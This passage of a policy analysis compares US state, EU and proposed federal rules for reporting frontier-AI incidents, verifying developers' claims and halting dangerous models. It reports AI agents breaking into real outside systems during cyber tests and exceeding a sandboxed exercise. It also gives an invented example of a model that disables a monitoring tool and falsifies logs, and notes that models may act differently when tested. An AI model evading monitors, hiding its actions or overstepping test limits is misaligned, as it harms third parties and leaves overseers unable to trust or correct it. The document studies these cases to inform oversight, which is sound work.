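Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify is debatable. It injured nobody. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But a lawyer could argue that finding a hole in a network is not deception, or that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe. So the reporting duty may not have covered an incident that prompted bills in Congress. A report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-authored concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents,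 and this definition seems the obvious place to start.

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under California's wording, a company that noticed odd traffic in May but understood it only in July, as OpenAI did, could say it discovered the incident in July. In New York or Illinois, a prosecutor could at least ask whether a reasonable company would have concluded earlier that an incident had occurred.

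An incident report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state before the developer did. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

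According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU Code instead requires a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective actions, and a root cause analysis. After the first report, the company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This fuller report would be much more useful to an official deciding whether to stop a model than California's, which would mainly identify whom to contact.

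### Who reads the documents

The public may not see the full safety frameworks and transparency reports, because all three state laws allow a developer to redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. These exceptions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the company decides what to remove, and the statutes don't require it to send the state an unredacted copy.

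Only officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk, which all three states exempt from public records laws. In New York they go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency, where incident reports also go to the Attorney General. The public gets a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few large developers that it will be difficult to anonymize these reports and keep them informative.

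State officials may pass incident reports on to the federal government and others. Narayan suggests that New York could share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If a federal law or guidance document sets equivalent or stricter reporting standards, each state can let developers comply with that instead, though New York would still want copies of the incident reports.

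In the EU, the AI Office receives a company's unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. It receives the Model Report on the same terms, except where national security law requires redactions. The AI Act protects trade secrets by requiring the officials who receive them to keep them confidential. A regulator can do more with the full documents than the public can with a summary, but the public then has to trust the regulator to read them.

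### One model under SB 53

Suppose Larkspur, an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue, starts training a model in January and expects to use more than 10^26 operations. It needs no permission, and SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the state that it has started. In the safety framework already on its website, Larkspur promises that if a model can find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat the safeguards.

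Training ends in April, and Larkspur's engineers begin using the model to write code. Since internal use is not deployment, the company publishes nothing. But it assesses whether the model might get around internal controls and includes a summary of that assessment in its next confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services.

In June, tests show that the model can exploit unknown vulnerabilities. Larkspur could hire the testers and wait. It could also decide that its promise was too strict, replace it with a weaker one, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The 30 days run from the change, so it could apparently release the model first and explain the change afterwards, although the Attorney General might argue that the published version still applied. It clearly can't keep the promise on its website and ignore it.

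Larkspur hires the testers, who fail to defeat the safeguards, and releases the model in August. Its system card, published the same day, summarizes the results but omits details of the vulnerabilities. In September, thieves copy the weights. Nobody is injured, so SB 53 does not require Larkspur to report the theft.

On 3 October, Larkspur's staff discover that a copy of the model running inside the company switched off a monitoring tool and falsified the logs to hide it. If the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, Larkspur has until 18 October to report it. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may forward it to the governor or the federal government. The model stays on sale during this process unless Larkspur withdraws it.

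### Liability for a company's own words

The state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and they forbid any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. In the example, the Attorney General could sue Larkspur for skipping the promised tests, or for claiming to have run them when it hadn't. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so a person harmed by the model would need some other legal claim.

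A court only has to decide whether a company did what it wrote, which is much easier than deciding whether a model was safe. The rule on false statements also makes it risky for a company to tell the public that a model is harmless when internal tests suggest otherwise. But the company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The weakness is that the developer sets the standard. A rival's framework might promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for models with advanced cyber capabilities. If both companies released the same model without outside tests, Larkspur would have broken the law and the rival probably wouldn't have. The more precise promise creates more legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer one.

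Some pressures favor stricter thresholds. A framework must address every subject on the statutory list, a company that weakens it must publish its reasons, and rivals and reporters can compare versions. New York's office may adopt rules to implement the law and can consider further reporting requirements, whereas SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. But publicity and reporting rules won't necessarily produce a strict threshold, and a state can't fine a company for choosing a lax one.

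California's fines are also small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it. The EU maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Fines for several violations in California could add up, and a public lawsuit might hurt a developer's reputation more than its finances. Still, if delaying a release would cost tens of millions of dollars, the prospect of a $1 million fine is unlikely to determine whether the developer delays it.

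### The ban that New York removed

New York nearly set a standard that developers could not write for themselves. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained nearly the same test. Both bills would have let a court overrule a developer's judgment, even if the developer's own framework permitted deployment.

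Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make in the new year. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the amendment's signing to 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the entire original article. The new article contains no ban on releasing a model, however risky, so reports that New York removed the ban are correct. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week in March.

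The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their former level, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives as $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power, which leaves fewer developers with the heaviest duties.

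There was a reasonable case for dropping the ban, because there is no agreed method for measuring the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer could not have known in advance what a court would call unreasonable. But without the ban, a New York developer can publish an alarming risk assessment, follow a permissive framework and still release the model without violating the RAISE Act.

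### Why a state cannot halt a model

In all three states, the remedy for breaking the disclosure rules is a fine. The statutes do not authorize an official to suspend a model, delay a release or order a withdrawal, nor do they provide for a court to do so at an official's request. SB 53 mentions injunctions, but only to protect employees from retaliation.

From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licensing power that could halt deployment, but neither statute allows the state to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and nothing about the model's risks. The New York text and the Illinois General Assembly's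 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both set the penalty for operating without a current statement at $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs, so a company could ignore the requirement for a year and owe $365,000 in daily penalties.

The three laws leave remedies under other laws intact, so an attorney general might try to stop a model by suing under a general statute, such as one on consumer protection or public nuisance. A judge would have to decide whether a statute written for different problems applies to an AI model that has not yet harmed anyone. The EU has given its regulator, the Commission, more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's enforcement actions have been able to include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

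## How can a regulator check what developers report?

A regulator can check a developer's claims by reading its documents, testing the model, or relying on an outside assessor that does both. The European Commission may now do all three. American state officials mostly read what companies send them. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers, but only for the largest developers.

### Reading the documents

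To check a developer's report, a regulator needs the unredacted text and the right to ask for the material behind it. A competent reader with both can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the company kept to its own safety framework.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey on how people used the model. METR found that the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because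 other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

However, a regulator who only reads a developer's report can't find what the developer itself has missed. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across them in August because they were assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A regulator could have checked every sentence of the July disclosure without learning of the fourth incident.

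Other claims are too vague to check. If a company writes that its monitoring is "effective", an auditor has nothing to verify until someone specifies how much bad behavior the monitoring should catch. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks most of what companies publish about losing control of their models is this vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

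### Testing the model

The simplest form of access is an API, which lets a tester send requests to a model on the developer's servers. To learn the worst the model could do, the tester also needs a version without the usual safeguards, a view of the model's reasoning, and enough time to test it.

Outside testers often get less than this. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before the two agreed on the final text.

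A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown that it can do so. Failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing power. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had to use other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's quarterly update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

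Governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States. Their staff can be more independent than hired assessors, but government tests can go wrong too. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident and no longer allows internet access by default. A public body testing dangerous models needs very good containment, which even developers have struggled to achieve.

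The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But if the government keeps even its general methods secret, a developer can't reproduce a bad result and outsiders can't tell whether the test was sound.

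### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, illustrates what an outside assessor can learn from documents alone. It covered the part of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report that dealt with misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

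The rating depended on three claims Anthropic made in its *Risk Report* (2026): its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe forms. The company acknowledged that each model's covert abilities might be stronger than it believed, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grew.

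Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

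METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

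METR agreed that risk is low, but if a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that assurance may not carry over to its successor. The review gave no reason to halt a model in October, but it would have given a regulator good reason to demand better evidence before the next model. It also suggests that a regulator should read the unredacted text, since METR's view of the monitoring depended on it.

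METR had much more access for two documents, published on 5 November, about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

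METR could disclose that these redactions existed and mattered, which is better than nothing, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Deeper access makes an assessor better informed, but its conclusions are harder to check if the evidence stays secret.

### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would give outside assessors legal rights that METR has had to negotiate. It covers "very large" developers, which have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Other large frontier developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. An assessor under section 5 would also have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough.

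Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would prescribe corrective action, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

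A verifier could lose its license if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though it may also lead them to report too many.

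Very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first verifier with spare capacity received its license. If the rules took the full 180 days, the checks might not begin until about 18 months after enactment, or later.

The verifier could then demand timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models the developer used only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The bill then sets a series of deadlines.

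| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment report | Verifier | At least every six months |
| Description of corrective actions | Developer | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Verifier | 7 days after receiving the description |
| Response to the Under Secretary, and publication of the redacted report | Developer | 30 days after receiving the report |
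| Supplemental report, if an earlier finding no longer holds | Verifier | 7 days after determining this |
| Response to a supplemental report, with the verifier's opinion | Developer | 21 days after receiving it |
| Referral to the Secretary of Commerce | Verifier | 72 hours after determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The verifier must send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to edit it first. Anthropic had that chance with METR's work on Mythos 5.1. The lead assessor must also sign a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

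The developer must describe the corrective action it has taken or intends to take, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is enough. But section 5 does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might. Without such a rule, a developer could meet its deadlines with a poor plan, even if the verifier's signed opinion called the plan inadequate, though the Under Secretary would at least know about it.

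Between regular reports, the verifier must watch for new information. Suppose it reported in March that a developer's cyber safeguards were adequate, then concluded in May that a modified model could defeat them. It would have seven days from that conclusion to send a supplemental report, which must also assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. If it does, the 72-hour deadline for a referral also applies.

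These periods start only when the verifier makes its determination, so a verifier that was unsure of its evidence could spend weeks deciding without missing a deadline. The bill's 72 hours for a developer's incident report start at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as in New York and Illinois. The difference is hard to justify, since the verifier's referral is more urgent than the developer's report.

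The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to repeat a verifier's tests. This power would have suited METR's October findings because it lets an official ask for better evidence without taking a model away from its users.

The standard that verifiers must apply may be a harder problem than the deadlines. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. There is little agreement on how to measure either the benefits or the risk. A verifier hired for skill in testing whether a model can attack a power grid would also have to decide how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of mass deaths. Under this test, a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail.

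### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's yearly outside audits, due from 2028, could cover companies too small to need a federal verifier. But with a year between audits, an auditor could easily arrive after a company had replaced the model that caused concern. METR evaluated Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later.

The Illinois audits may never happen, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on AI developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, a yearly federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one.

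In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

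Until these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Office could read what companies gave it but could not compel them to provide more. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would let American officials obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request, but would not give them an equivalent right to test the model themselves.

### Who pays the verifier

Under section 5, each developer would choose and hire its own verifier. A verifier that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and the same incentive has compromised auditors in other industries. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the result. Section 5 contains no such clauses for licensed verifiers and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. It also does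 not restrict a developer from replacing a critical verifier with a more lenient one.

Lawsuits would do little to make verifiers careful. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except where someone dies or is seriously injured and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since no small firm could pay for a catastrophe. But it means that verifiers' main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their license.

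An evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no cash from them for its work, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not independent in any sense an accountant would recognize. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research, and it says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND program, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

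For a regulator, the most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. In October the company began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, without keeping a veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). These terms are better than those of METR's October review, but the arrangement is still voluntary, whereas a statutory right of access would not depend on the company's goodwill.

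It is harder to judge whether METR has been too soft. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and October, and in November it questioned whether the company had crossed a warning threshold. Each time, it also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. A captured reviewer might write the same reviews as an honest one would if the risk really was low.

Stricter rules on independence would reduce the number of qualified verifiers. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked at the companies that build them, or know people who do. If the Under Secretary excluded everyone with such ties, very few might be left to license.

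### Who reads the reports

There are few assessors. METR has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. It has placed six people at Anthropic, and placing six at each of five developers would take 30. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-authored concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's list of contributors illustrates how small the field is. By the time the report appeared, one of its writers had joined the state office that receives developers' reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

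The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary's office a lot to read. With five very large developers, it would normally receive at least ten assessment reports a year, ten responses to them, twenty summaries of the risks of internal use and five compliance audits. That makes 45 documents, not counting any that result from incidents, supplemental reports or new models. Anthropic's August report alone was 186 pages long. The same office would also have to write the rules, license the verifiers and settle disputes over redactions.

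The bill would charge large developers a fee only to cover the cost of registering them, and the sponsors' summary mentions no funding for the rest of the office's work. An understaffed office could still file every report on time and would probably notice a 72-hour referral. It would be much less likely to notice that a verifier's tests had become too easy to be informative, which is close to what METR found when it tested Mythos 5.

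Congress would get some warning of a shortage of verifiers. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry.

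## How would a legal power to halt a model work?

An independent verifier that discovers an imminent danger can only report it. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to stop the model. The Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model immediately, without going to court first. That first order would last at most 45 days. Keeping the model out of use for longer would require a written finding that a judge could review.

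Section 8 is part of H.R. 9925, the version of the FRONTIER Act that House members introduced in July 2026. Other proposals would require officials to persuade a judge. None of the American proposals had become law as of early December 2026, but the European Commission can already have a model withdrawn from the market.

### The trigger for an order

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary would have to find that a model's development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" before halting it. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The bill's definition counts cyber weapons alongside biological and nuclear ones. It doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it exempts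 lawful activity by the federal government.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be near, but perhaps not the harm. A risk can exist today even if the disaster would be years away. On this reading, almost any catastrophic risk would qualify, and the word "imminent" would add nothing. A court would probably resist this reading, especially in a section about emergencies, but the text does not rule it out.

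The bill also sets no probability threshold. In the hypothetical calculation about testing and halting, a flagged model had a 7.4% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and halting it was clearly worthwhile. A Secretary could reasonably call that a material risk, but the developer could reply that a disaster with a 7.4% chance of happening is not impending.

The trigger for a halt does not include the model's benefits, although licensed verifiers must weigh them. The Secretary could act on the risk alone, without a verifier's referral.

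A finding must be in writing and state its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk in question, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. This requirement is sensible, but it gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods, because publishing them creates an obligation to use them.

The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who has the technical staff, but can reject that official's advice for or against a halt.

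### What the Secretary could stop

Section 8 covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework or a verifier. The Secretary could halt a training run, a research model inside a company, or a product with millions of users. The power would have covered the OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, even though OpenAI had never deployed it. But to halt it, the Secretary would have needed to show a material risk of something far worse than that break-in.

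An order could halt a model only for particular people, purposes or means of access, or only until certain safeguards were in place. A narrow order does less damage than a full halt if the alarm turns out to be false. For instance, if a model could break into power-grid software, the Secretary might let vetted security teams keep using it and restore everyone else's access once the developer had installed a working filter.

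Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to any model made by altering the halted model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. Without this rule, a developer could evade the order by making a trivial change and renaming the model.

The rule on derived models extends the halt to any model developed after the order arrives and trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against today's model could delay its successor, even if the successor was safer. The Secretary could exempt the successor, but only at the developer's request.

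However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights and was fine-tuning them independently, even if the order covered the resulting model.

### From the first order to a renewal

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force when Larkspur, the invented company in the SB 53 example, reported that its model had switched off a monitoring tool. Suppose also that Commerce Department staff concluded that copies of the model could escape and attack hospital networks.

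Normally the Secretary would first have to notify Larkspur and give it a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, which the bill calls an opportunity to cure. If the danger was too immediate for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order at once, with a written explanation for skipping the notice, and then promptly offer the opportunity to cure. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and the technical assessment can come later.

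| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Larkspur requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, and Larkspur sues the same day |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed if there had been no final order |
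| 52 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule for the case |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 days |

Larkspur could speed this up by requesting the hearing early, though it would then have less time to prepare. If it made the request on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. If Larkspur didn't request a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order once the ten days had passed.

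At the hearing, the Secretary must prove that "adequate evidence supports the order", a standard the bill doesn't define. Larkspur would get all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception here for classified material, which could cause trouble if the evidence came from an intelligence agency.

The Secretary's burden of proof is less demanding than it sounds, because the Secretary also decides whether it has been met and chooses any hearing officer who conducts the proceedings. A developer might still win by showing that Commerce had misread a test, and even a developer that lost would have the government's evidence to use in court.

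The deadlines favor the developer. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and only after deciding the hearing that the developer requested. If the Secretary hadn't decided it by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and the developer could go ahead with the model. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts were materially different.

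The Secretary could, however, renew a final order every 90 days indefinitely, as long as each renewal included a new finding based on the facts at the time. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has ended. Larkspur could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days, though the Secretary could summarily reject a second application that contained nothing new.

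Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order would be public, apart from redactions. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but a provisional order against an internal research model could begin and end without the public hearing of it.

### When a judge can intervene

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thought Commerce had misunderstood the evidence would have to wait for the final order. It is less clear whether a developer could immediately argue that a particular order violated its free speech or due process rights, since the exception seems to cover challenges to the law, not to how an official applied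 it.

If a provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, a court would never examine the evidence behind it, so a Secretary could take a model out of use for 45 days on a weak pretext. A developer may replace its best model within three months, so 45 days could be half the time that model is the developer's best. The prompt notice to Congress is some protection, but a committee can't lift an order.

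After a final order, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The bill requires the court to move as fast as it can but sets no deadline for a ruling. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. Either side could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days.

The court could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful, which is the usual test for decisions by US agencies. The judge would ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and would not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. That deference makes sense for difficult technical questions, but it would give a developer less protection against a poor judgment that the Secretary had explained well.

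### Penalties, and the only federal route

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could therefore owe $450 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to break it, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. These penalties would make defiance much less attractive to a business than the state disclosure laws do.

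The Attorney General could ask the court to enforce an order without proving irreparable harm, which a party seeking an injunction normally has to do. A developer could challenge the validity of a final order only in its own lawsuit, not as a defense in the enforcement case, and would have to comply in the meantime.

Section 8 would also restrain the government, as the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could declare any other such restriction unenforceable. This matters because the executive branch has already acted without Congress. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

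The clause would not necessarily end this practice, since it applies only if officials act in substantial part because they see an imminent catastrophic risk. If they restricted a model to keep it from a foreign rival, they could say that their concern was ordinary national security and that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to prove the real reason, which is difficult if the government gives no specific reason, as happened in June. A stronger clause would cover any order that halts a frontier model because of its capabilities.

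### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A request for withdrawal or recall only has to meet the general requirement of being necessary and appropriate, so the Commission wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was imminent or that it would kill a particular number of people.

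In practice, a case might well end in a negotiated settlement. The AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Negotiation may produce a better remedy than a recall, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that is already attacking computers.

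A recall under Article 93 has no expiry date, so the developer would have to persuade the Commission to lift it or challenge it in the EU's courts. A court challenge doesn't automatically suspend the recall. The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall apply to models on the market. Article 93 gives it no express power to stop a training run or a model that a company uses only internally, whereas the FRONTIER Act would cover both.

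### Making officials go to court

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Politico first reported the draft, and the company confirmed in October that it was circulating it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The bill uses the familiar thresholds for casualties and damage, and the imminent threat must involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

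The draft requires the agency to go to court before halting a model, which Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework had listed in June as one of several possible limits on the agency's power. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this choice, since it would be subject to the law and had just been through a halt it considered unjustified. But the requirement is also easy to defend, because an official who has to convince a judge before stopping a product is less likely to act on a rumor or punish a company for its politics.

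The drawback is that a dangerous model would stay available while Commerce prepared its case. The delay need not be long, since federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is strong. But early evidence is often not that strong, and it is hard to imagine a government lawyer winning a suspension with what OpenAI's engineers knew in May about their agents' network traffic.

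ARI proposes letting officials issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, before any court review. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

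In US administrative law, substantial evidence usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is less than proof that the conclusion is probably right. If ARI means this usual standard, the government would have a fair chance of keeping a halt in place with incomplete evidence, and ARI's main advantage over section 8 would be speed. A judge would see the case within days, while under section 8 a developer could wait six weeks.

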